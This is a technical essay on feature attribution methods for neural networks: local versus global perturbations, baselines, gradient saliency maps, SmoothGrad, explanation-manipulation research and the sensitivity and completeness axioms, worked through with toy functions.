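# Local and global perturbations and the choice of baseline in feature attribution

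## Two ways to change an input, and what an attribution is

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. When an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", an attribution method gives every pixel a number, and the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) lists debugging among the uses, along with showing a doctor which part of a scan led a network to predict a condition. Most of the methods are based on changing the input and observing how the output changes. They differ in how far they change the input and towards what, and two reasonable choices can rank the same features in opposite order.

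### The basic terms

Here, a model is a function f that takes n continuous numbers, called features, and returns a single number. For example, the function f(T, w) = 0.3·(20 − T) + 0.1·w is a toy model of the heat a house needs, in kilowatts, when the outdoor temperature is T degrees Celsius and the wind speed is w metres per second. When T = 5 and w = 5, the model returns 5 kilowatts. A neural network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, but we can use the score of a single class as f.

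An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed to the output. For the cold day above, a natural attribution is 4.5 kilowatts for the temperature and 0.5 for the wind. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of the features. They argue that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they have in mind, at least tacitly, what would have happened without it. For the house, a still day at 20 degrees is a sensible baseline because the model then returns zero. It is much less clear what absence would be for a pixel or a word.

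The displacement of a feature is its actual value minus its baseline value, here −15 degrees for the temperature and 5 metres per second for the wind. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe attribution as dividing the difference in output between input and baseline among the features, according to their displacements. (They subtract the input from the baseline, which only flips the signs.) The problem, they point out, is that there are infinitely many ways to split one number into n parts.

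A perturbation is any change to the input, say from 5 degrees to 5.1, or from 5 to 20. The gradient is the list of the function's slopes at the input, one slope per feature. To get the slope for feature i, add a small amount δ to that feature alone and take the value that

(f(x with δ added to feature i) − f(x)) / δ

approaches as δ shrinks to zero. The house model has slopes of −0.3 kilowatts per degree and 0.1 kilowatts per metre per second, on this day and on every other.

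### Small changes and outright replacement

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the distinction between local and global attribution. A local attribution method describes how the output changes under infinitesimally small perturbations around the original input. A global attribution method describes the effect of a feature on the output relative to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues noticed that several popular methods, despite their different algorithms, all multiply a slope-like quantity by the input. The inventors of one such method had added the multiplication because it made heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues gave a better justification, which is that it turns a local attribution into a global one.

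According to Ancona and colleagues, someone who wants to push the output in a certain direction needs local attributions, as when an attacker alters an image as little as possible to make a classifier fail. Someone who wants to know what the presence of a feature did to the output needs global attributions, and Ancona and colleagues think this is usually what people want from an explanation.

Perturbations can also be called local or global. A local perturbation is infinitesimally small, and the gradient measures its effect. A global perturbation replaces one or more features with reference values, however far these are from the original values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. In its example near the local end, a pixel's colour values change from (232, 216, 231) to (233, 216, 231), and the cat score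 falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. At the global end, one covers a patch of the image with grey or with part of a dog photograph and runs the model again.

The gradient has well-understood mathematics and needs no reference value, but Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anyone would ask why a network made its prediction rather than the one for an almost identical input. Turning a feature off is closer to a question that people do ask, but it requires choosing a reference value and running the model again for every feature or patch. They place integrated gradients between these two extremes, as a method that averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

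One can write the spectrum down as a formula. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the model's response to perturbations. Subtract some perturbation from the input, multiply each feature's score by the amount of its change, add up the products, and compare the sum with the actual drop in output. The average squared error is what they call infidelity. Which scores have the least infidelity depends on the perturbations one feeds in. If a perturbation lowers feature i alone by a step s, the best score for that feature is

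(f(x) − f(x with s subtracted from feature i)) / s.

As s goes to zero, the score becomes the gradient. When s equals the feature's value, the step sets the feature to zero, and the score times s equals the resulting change in output. Perturbations that change several features at once lead to other known methods, such as Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched on.

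For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the score depends on the size of the step. A vanishing step gives a score of 6, a step of 1 toward zero gives (9 − 4)/1 = 5, and the full step to zero gives 9/3 = 3. Multiplying these scores by 3, the distance to zero, gives 18, 15 and 9, while the output actually changes by 9 over that distance. Infidelity can't be used to choose among the three scores, because its user has to pick the perturbations first.

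This example also shows why the literature disagrees about whether gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, is local or global. For x² it returns 18, which is in the units of the output, like a global attribution, but comes from the slope at a single point, like a local one. Ancona and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues class the method as global. *GANMEX* (2020) classes it as local because it relies on infinitesimal perturbations. Both labels are partly right, so "hybrid" seems the better word for any method that combines local slopes with the full distance to a baseline.

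Software also uses these terms inconsistently. Captum's implementation of *Integrated Gradients* for PyTorch models has an option to multiply by input minus baseline, and its developers call the result global with the multiplier and local without it. Even without the multiplier, the method averages gradients along the path from baseline to input, so the result is not local. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) instead calls local methods "sensitivity" methods and those that use a baseline "salience" methods. This is confusing because a "saliency map" usually shows the gradient, which is local.

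Mucsányi and colleagues use "local explanation" in yet another sense, to mean an explanation of one particular case, such as why a bank's model rejected a loan application, rather than an account of the whole system, such as the differential equations of an epidemic model. They stress that this distinction is independent of the size of the perturbation, so a local explanation may use either local or global perturbations. Their example is a method by Zintgraf and colleagues that removes a patch of an image by filling it with plausible alternatives. The explanation is local because it holds only for that image, while the perturbation is global because the new content may differ from the old by any amount. The change is also local in the everyday, spatial sense, because the patch is small.

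The contrast between tiny changes and a baseline has since spread from input features to *data attribution*, which credits a model's output to its training examples. *Integrated Influence* (2025) criticises existing data attribution methods for looking only at a very small neighbourhood of the current training data and for lacking a baseline.

### The investment example

Ancona and colleagues illustrate their distinction with a simple model. Two investments, x1 and x2, grow over ten years into a total capital of C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, whatever the starting sums, so an investor should put the next dollar into x2, which returns almost ten times as much.

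Now suppose that an investor puts 100,000 dollars into x1 and 1,000 into x2, and ends up with 115,000. Against a baseline of zero, x1 contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars and x2 contributed 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, which must be a slip, since the total requires 10,000.) The ranking has reversed, but this is not a contradiction, because x2 has the better rate of return while x1 made the larger contribution. Yeh and colleagues conclude that one should compare local attributions with local ones and global with global.

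| | x1 | x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution in dollars, baseline of 0 in each | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Contribution in dollars, baseline of 1,000 in each | 103,950 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table shows that the baseline matters even for a function this simple. If the baseline is somebody who put 1,000 dollars into each investment, the investor's displacement is 99,000 in x1 and zero in x2, so x2 contributes nothing.

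For a linear model that sums coefficients c_i times features φ_i, a local perturbation yields c_i, while turning the feature off yields c_i·φ_i. In the example, these values are 10 and 10,000 for x2, and the two methods put different investments first. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues gives the same two expressions but concludes that local equals global for linear models and that the spectrum between them collapses into a single point. Ancona and colleagues invite the same misreading when they remark, shortly after their own example, that the local and global tasks converge only when the model is linear.

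Local and global perturbations give the same result for linear models only after one multiplies the gradient by the displacement. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the step s drops out of the ratio given above, and a tiny step and a full one produce the same score. The gradient times the displacement is then exactly the change in output from moving the feature to its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they tabulate agree on linear models, but each of these methods already includes the multiplication, explicitly or implicitly. Mucsányi and colleagues supply the correction elsewhere in their book, where they call c_i·φ_i the net contribution of a feature and c_i its relative contribution.

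In the house model, a slope is in kilowatts per degree, while a contribution is in kilowatts. Switching the thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the slope from −0.3 to about −0.17 and the displacement from −15 to −27, but their product stays at 4.5 kilowatts. A ranking by gradient therefore depends on the choice of units. Mucsányi and colleagues accept the coefficient as a measure of importance only if the features share a scale and are uncorrelated. It makes sense to compare the gradients of the two investments because they share a scale, both being in dollars.

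### A function in which either feature is enough

Linear models are easy for a further reason: every term contains a single feature, so nobody has to ask whose it is. A minimal departure from this is the function

g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2,

with both features between 0 and 1. It returns 0 when both features are 0, and it returns 1 when x1 alone is 1, when x2 alone is 1, and when both are. In between it rises smoothly; at (0.5, 0.5), for instance, it is 0.75. One can think of two smoke detectors on one alarm, where either detector is enough to set it off. If x1 and x2 are the probabilities of two independent events, g is the probability that at least one of them happens.

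The product term is hard to attribute. Deng and colleagues argue that a term containing one feature belongs to that feature, and that an interaction between two features belongs only to those two, but this doesn't settle how the two should split it. In g, with both features at 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so the product term cancels as much as either feature adds. Removing both features drops the output from 1 to 0, so it can hardly be right that neither mattered. Yet one can argue that x1 did not matter, because x2 would have produced the same output without it, and the same argument applies to x2.

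Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network similar to g. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output. They describe this as saturation. Neither a local perturbation nor a one-at-a-time global perturbation shows any effect, although the two inputs together account for the whole output. A larger step is therefore not enough by itself when features are redundant. The function g has the same redundancy without the sharp corner, so its slopes exist at every point and change gradually, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

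## Local perturbations: what the gradient measures

At the point (0.9, 0.9), the smoke-detector function g returns 0.99. Its slope is 1 − x2 for the first feature and 1 − x1 for the second, so the gradient there is (0.1, 0.1). The gradient attribution uses these slopes as scores. Each score is the exact rate at which the output changes at that point as one feature varies and the other is held fixed.

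Unlike a linear model, a deep network has different slopes at different inputs, so its gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one point. If h_i is the change in feature i, then

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i (slope for feature i) · h_i,

and the approximation generally gets worse as the changes grow.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, too many slopes to read as a list, so a saliency map displays them as a picture. It takes the absolute value of every slope, merges the three colour channels of each pixel into one number, and shows that number as brightness. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the original saliency paper by Simonyan and colleagues keeps the largest of the three values, while later work adds them up. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, cap the values at the 99th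 percentile because the map may otherwise come out almost entirely black. They also explain that dropping the sign often helps because the slopes for "ball" are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although both are balls. Without the sign, however, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

The gradient needs no baseline and depends only on the model's behaviour at the actual input, whereas covering a patch with grey produces an image that may be unlike any the network was trained on. The gradient also takes little compute. Nudging 150,000 features one at a time would take 150,001 runs of the model, but backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass.

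The gradient is the right tool for questions about small changes. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. To first order, the most effective attack moves every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope, which changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With 150,000 features, an average absolute slope of 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the class score changes by 1.5, although no single feature contributes much.

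### Saturation

The same gradient can underestimate the effect of a large change. If both features of g drop from 0.9 to 0, the slopes predict that the output falls by 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but it falls by 0.99.

The error doesn't come from either feature alone. The function g is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed, so setting x1 to zero lowers the output by exactly the 0.09 that the slope predicts. The missing 0.81 is the product x1·x2, the overlap between the two detectors, and it shows up only when both change together. The slopes shrink steadily on the way up from zero:

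| Point | Output | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.99 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

Most of the rise happens early, so the gradient is small by (0.9, 0.9). This is the saturation described in the previous section, except that here it happens gradually.

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but changing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Giving this feature a score of zero therefore violates the sensitivity axiom, which the next section covers.

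Classifiers also have a flattening step built into their last layer. The softmax function turns the class scores s_1, s_2 and so on into probabilities,

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

and the slope of p_i with respect to its own score is p_i(1 − p_i). That is 0.25 at a probability of one half and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the surer the classifier, the fainter the gradient of its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note the same problem for the gradient of the training loss, which is so close to zero for confident predictions that stray disturbances can drown it. Taking the gradient of the raw class score avoids the softmax, though not any flattening in the layers before it.

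### Units

As the temperature example in the house model showed, a slope depends on the units of its input, and this can badly distort a ranking. The wind's slope is 0.1 with speed in metres per second, but 0.001 in centimetres per second and 100 in kilometres per second. Using kilometres per second would make wind look far more important than temperature.

This problem mostly doesn't affect images, because all pixels share one scale. For weather records or loan applications, a common fix is to multiply each slope by a typical variation of its feature, such as its standard deviation in the data. This removes the units, but the score then depends on the data chosen to measure the variation as well as on the input and the model.

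### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of deep networks look grainy. In the raw map that Smilkov and colleagues show for a photograph of a gazelle, bright specks are scattered across the picture and match the animal only roughly. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the map may be faithful because the network really does rely on scattered pixels, or that the gradient may fluctuate sharply over changes in the input too small to matter, so that its value at any one point is partly accidental.

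To support the second explanation, they took an image and a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, moved from one to the other in small steps, and tracked the slopes for a single pixel. The image classifier, Inception v3, classified every image along the way correctly, but the changes in the slopes were large even compared with the largest slope in the image. A plausible mechanism is that a network built from ReLUs consists of many linear pieces, so its slopes are constant within a piece and jump at the borders, and ordinary training gives no reason for the jumps to be small.

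A construction by Srinivas and Fleuret shows that a function's gradient can change greatly while its output barely changes. Adding the ripple 0.001·sin(1000·x1) to g changes no output by more than 0.001. But with x2 at 0.9, the slope for x1, which was 0.1 at every x1, now swings between −0.9 and 1.1, and a move of about 0.003 in x1 can take it from one extreme to the other.

SmoothGrad, the remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

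(1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k),

where ∇f is the gradient of f, n is the number of noisy copies, and each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With enough copies, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of f, and σ sets the width of the blur. For the rippled g, the averaging multiplies the ripple's contribution to the slope by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). At σ = 0.001 about 61% of it survives. At σ = 0.01 practically nothing does, and the slope for x1 is back at 0.1.

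The cancellation works only if the slopes keep their signs until they are averaged. Mucsányi and colleagues describe averaging saliency maps, which no longer have signs. In the example, averaging absolute values gives about 0.64 instead of 0.1, because the upswings and downswings then add up.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the method by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map is. They found that a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values best balanced the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the image, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Training the network on noisy images also cleaned up the maps, and combining this training with smoothing worked best. These results are evidence that the maps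 look better, which is weaker than evidence that they describe the network better.

Later work gives reason for caution about σ. *SAM (2020)* compared maps made at σ = 0.2 with maps of the same images made at 0.1 and 0.3, and found large differences for two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet. The maps were much more stable for versions of the two networks trained to be robust. As σ grew, the robust ResNet's maps became smoother, but the standard ResNet's became noisier, even though SmoothGrad is meant to reduce noise. It also remains an open question whether the noise encodes real features of the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models (2025)* concedes that it may, but still uses SmoothGrad to clean its maps.

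SmoothGrad is still a local method, because it measures infinitesimal changes around several nearby points instead of one and never removes a feature. It therefore does little against saturation. Averaging the gradient of g around (0.9, 0.9) gives (0.1, 0.1) for any σ, if the formula is extended past 1, because the slopes are linear and the noise cancels. For Nielsen and colleagues' function at x = 2, the average slope equals the probability that the noise carries x below 1, which is less than one in a million at σ = 0.2 and about 16% at σ = 1. At σ = 1 the noise is as wide as the distance to the corner, so the changes to the input are large but not directed towards a chosen baseline. Strong noise also loses one of the gradient's advantages, because the model has to process grainy images that may be unlike its training data.

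### Adding one function to every class score

The raw class score avoids the softmax's flattening, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that its gradient can change arbitrarily while the classifier's probabilities stay the same. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels. This holds even if the number depends on the input. For example, if x1 is a pixel in a corner of the image, adding 100·x1 to both the cat and dog scores of a two-class classifier doesn't change its probabilities for any image. But it raises the slope of the cat score for that pixel by 100, so the pixel would stand out more than the cat on a saliency map. The right choice of added function can give an image's map any appearance. Training doesn't favour one version of the classifier over the other,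 because the standard loss depends only on the probabilities.

A user can avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the probability, or of the cat score minus the dog score, because the added function cancels in both. But the gradient of the probability is again small when the prediction is confident, the score difference explains only the choice between those two classes, and neither method helps against ripples.

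The maps of ordinary networks look sensible even though they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. One can read the score as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant. The gradient of the cat score would then show how to make an image more typical of a cat, rather than what separates cats from dogs in the classifier's decision.

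They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network. One training penalty, score-matching, pushed the class scores towards the true density of the images, and another, anti-score-matching, pushed them away from it. A third penalised large gradients. They generated images by following each network's gradient uphill from random inputs, and used a separately trained network to classify the results.

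| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The saliency maps followed a similar pattern, clearest for score-matching and the gradient penalty and noisiest for anti-score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and checked how well the standard network still classified the image. It did better when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own.

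That result is awkward for anyone who takes a saliency map to show what its own network relies on. It doesn't contradict the gradient as a measure of small changes, because replacing pixels is a large change. The support for the density hypothesis is also less clear than it looks. The gradient penalty wasn't designed to model any density, yet it did best in the generation test, and score-matching penalises large gradients too, so smoother slopes may explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient penalty's success surprising and leave it unexplained, along with why ordinary training should align the scores with the density. They advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores if possible.

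### Steering the map

Srinivas and Fleuret change the model and leave the image alone, but one can also do the reverse. Since g equals 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2), the point (0.95, 0.8) gives the same output as (0.9, 0.9), which is 0.99. The gradient at the new point is (0.2, 0.05). After this small change in the input, the first feature scores four times as high as the second, although the two scored equally before.

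Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) did this to real classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They first shifted every pixel value of 512 correctly classified photographs up or down by 8 at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This held for the plain gradient, for integrated gradients and for DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. The figure overstates the change, because a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Deliberate changes of the same size, made in up to 300 small steps, did alter the overall shape. In one example, they moved the map's focus from a truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated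 gradients were the hardest of the three to attack, but far from immune.

The mechanism is curvature. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by roughly H·δ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which record how fast each slope changes as each feature moves. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, and nobody can manipulate its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues add that many features make matters worse. For a single nonlinear unit applied to a weighted sum, shifting every feature by ε in the direction of its weight changes the slopes by a proportion that grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and so with the number of features. (In this simplest case all slopes change by the same proportion, which leaves their ranking alone. Reordering the features takes a more complicated network.)

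Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and steered maps towards a target of their choice. Starting from a photograph, they adjusted the pixels to minimise

‖map − target map‖² + γ·‖new output − old output‖²,

where γ sets how strongly to hold the output in place. In one case a picture of a dog acquired the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a message that it had been manipulated. They tried six attribution methods on a network called VGG-16, with 100 images for each method. No image changed its class, the median change in the network's output was around 0.001, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals.

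Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on the manipulation. Points with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can turn the gradient a long way, as on the curve through (0.9, 0.9) and (0.95, 0.8). The gradient's direction can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the limit doesn't protect them. The researchers therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version, when they compute the map, and leave the classifier unchanged. A parameter β controls how sharp the bend is, and lowering it to around 1 restored maps close to the originals. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they proved that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network with a suitable noise distribution. Using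 softplus takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this works much less well. The smoothed map describes the rounded network, which differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves point out that the gradient correctly measures the slopes before and after the attack, and that the slopes really are different, so it is the network that is fragile. This defence of the gradient is sound, but it doesn't much help a doctor who has to decide where to take a biopsy and gets two different maps for two scans that look alike.

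### Whether anyone asks the question

Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the gradient gives the true rate at which the prediction changes with each pixel, but deny that it identifies what caused the prediction. Their more basic objection, already mentioned, is that nobody has reason to ask how a prediction compares with the prediction for an almost identical input.

In sensitivity analysis, engineers ask a very similar question, namely how strongly a model's output responds to small changes or errors in its inputs. If the thermometer in the house model is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the slope of −0.3 kilowatts per degree means that the heating estimate may be off by 0.03 kilowatts. Comparing the cold day with a windless day at 20 degrees would not help here, since nobody doubts that it was cold. The investor with one more dollar to invest and the attacker looking for the most sensitive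 pixels also need to know the effect of small changes to the current input.

The reply defends the gradient but not the usual reading of a saliency map. A person who looks at the map to find out why the network classified an image as a cat wants to know what the ears and whiskers contributed, not what would happen if they were one shade darker. Sensitivity analysis also deals with errors of a definite size, so it needs slopes that hold over the whole range of the error. In the rippled version of g, an error of 0.01 in x1 changes the output by at most 0.003, while a slope of 1.1 predicts a change of 0.011. This is a better reason to use SmoothGrad than the look of its maps. If the measurement errors are Gaussian, one can set σ to their standard deviation, and the averaged gradient is then the slope of the linear model that best fits the outputs over that range.

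## The sensitivity axiom and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the problem of saturation into a formal test. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input. So they started with axioms, properties that every attribution method should have, and checked existing methods against them.

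### The axioms and the ReLU example

Let f be the model, x the input and x′ the baseline. Three of the axioms matter here:

- Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ in only one feature and f(x) ≠ f(x′), that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity(b): if f doesn't depend on a feature at all, that feature gets an attribution of zero.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

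In the house model, the attributions of 4.5 kilowatts for temperature and 0.5 for wind are complete, because they add up to the model's output of 5 kilowatts and the output at the baseline is 0. On a windless day at 5 degrees, only the temperature would differ from the baseline, so Sensitivity(a) would require a non-zero score for temperature. If the house also had a humidity sensor that the model ignored, Sensitivity(b) would require a score of zero for humidity.

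The framework comes from economics, where the function gives the cost of a shared project and the features are the participants' demands. Completeness means that the participants' shares add up to the total cost. Sensitivity(b), which economists call Dummy, means that a participant whose demand doesn't affect the cost pays nothing.

To show that the gradient violates Sensitivity(a), Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

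f(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0

f(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1

The only feature has changed and the output has risen by 1, yet the gradient gives that feature a score of zero because the function is flat at 2. Multiplying the slope by the displacement also gives zero, since 0 × 2 = 0. The gradient does satisfy Sensitivity(b), because a function that doesn't depend on a feature has a slope of zero for it everywhere.

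Other methods fail for similar reasons. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two variants of the gradient that produce cleaner maps, pass a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is on at the input. In the example, the ReLU is on at 0 but off at the input, 2, so both methods miss its effect. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs around the input can also fail, because they may sample only the flat part.

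Completeness is the stronger requirement, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that x and x′ differ only in feature i, that f(x) ≠ f(x′), and that unchanged features get a score of zero. Then

attribution of i = sum of all attributions = f(x) − f(x′) ≠ 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues leave out the condition about unchanged features, but the proof depends on it. A rule that always credits the whole difference to the first feature is complete, yet it gives the second feature zero even when only that feature has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this condition as a separate axiom called missingness, although they too derive Sensitivity(a) from completeness without using it. The omission does not affect integrated gradients, which multiply each feature's score by its displacement and so give an unchanged feature zero.

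### The argument against the gradient

The case against the gradient as an attribution has four steps:

1. An attribution explains the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline.
2. If only one feature differs between the two, that feature accounts for the whole difference.
3. The gradient can give that feature a score of zero.
4. So the gradient is not an acceptable attribution method.

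A defender of local attribution can reject the premise that an attribution explains a difference from a baseline, even though it is hard to deny that a lone changed feature accounts for such a difference. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, which correctly measures the effect of a small change there. Whether it violates the axiom depends on the baseline, which is not used to compute the gradient. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the output is 1 at both points, so there is no difference to explain and zero is the right score.

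The disagreement is between local and global attribution, as Ancona and colleagues define them. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the global question as what made the function reach its value "and not zero". The axiom therefore favours one question over another and doesn't expose a miscalculation. Still, the argument holds against the usual reading of a saliency map, because that reading tacitly accepts the premise about baselines.

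One can construct the opposite example, in which a complete method looks wrong to somebody who has the local question in mind. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give these scores:

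| Input | Output | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three inputs the output responds three times as strongly to x1 as to x2, but x2 has the higher score at the first, the scores tie at the second, and x1 has the higher score at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but the scores correctly account for the whole increase in output from (0, 0). The slope is steeper in x2 along two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5), but along only a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

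They also prove that the conflict is general. They call a map weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout any region in which the function is linear, as the gradient does. No such map can be complete. In a region where the function is linear but not flat, the output changes from point to point, while the map and therefore its sum stay fixed. (Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader version, in which any formula may combine the map with the input to recover the output.)

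### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

The word has two other common uses in this literature, and neither refers to the axiom.

Sensitivity analysis often squares the slopes, so that feature i gets (∂f/∂x_i)². *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) mentions its use in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling, and notes that the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. They therefore explain the function's local variation rather than its value. For an image, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the heatmap shows which pixels to change to make the picture look more or less like the predicted class to the system. Sensitivity analysis violates Sensitivity(a), because the squared slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero at x = 2.

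The sensitivity of an explanation is how much it changes when something else changes slightly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists several versions, depending on whether the change is to the input, a single attribute such as gender or race, the model, or the settings of the explanation method. The manipulated saliency maps in the previous section are sensitive in this sense, which is a defect, whereas satisfying Sensitivity(a) is supposed to be a merit. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. In the ReLU example, the gradient stays at zero when x moves from 2 to 2.1, so the explanation is stable but still violates the axiom.

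Even papers about the axioms don't always use "Sensitivity" for the same one. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025), the term refers to Sensitivity(b).

### When two features change together

Sensitivity(a) applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature, so it does not apply to a photograph with a black image as its baseline, because the two differ in nearly all of their 150,000 features.

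Sensitivity(a) detects saturation along a single feature, as in the ReLU function, but misses saturation that comes from redundancy. The smoke-detector function g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 is an example. At (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0), although the output has risen to 1 from 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The axiom doesn't apply here because two features differ. Choosing another baseline doesn't help. If only x1 changes, by h, the output changes by (1 − x2)·h and the slope is 1 − x2, so the slope is zero only if the output hasn't changed. The gradient therefore never violates Sensitivity(a) on g, for any input and any baseline.

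Completeness does detect it, since the scores should add up to 1. It also rules out single-feature occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records the drop in output. Since either detector alone sets off the alarm, the scores are (0, 0). Yet occlusion always satisfies Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs from the baseline, its score is exactly the difference in output. This makes occlusion a good example of a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a) without being complete. (Sarpong and Commey offer the gradient as their example, which the ReLU function refutes.)

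However, completeness barely constrains how the total is divided among features. For g it allows (0.5, 0.5), but also (1, 0) and (3, −2). Sarpong and Commey note that when several features differ, it guarantees only that at least one of them gets a non-zero score. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) derives an approximate form of completeness for its method, but doesn't claim Sensitivity(a), because the method compares inputs that generally differ in many features.

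### Contradictions in nearby axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness and Sensitivity(b) "overly restrictive". Part of their case is that small changes to these axioms lead to contradictions.

One such change is to drop the baseline and require the attributions to add up to f(x) itself. This is the conservation equation of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The requirement conflicts with Sensitivity(b) for a model that always returns 7. The model depends on no feature, so every score should be zero, but the scores should also add up to 7. The house model has a milder form of this problem. It multiplies out to 6 − 0.3·T + 0.1·w, and the 6 kilowatts belong to neither the temperature nor the wind. A baseline solves the problem because the constant appears in the outputs for both the input and the baseline, so subtracting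 one from the other cancels it.

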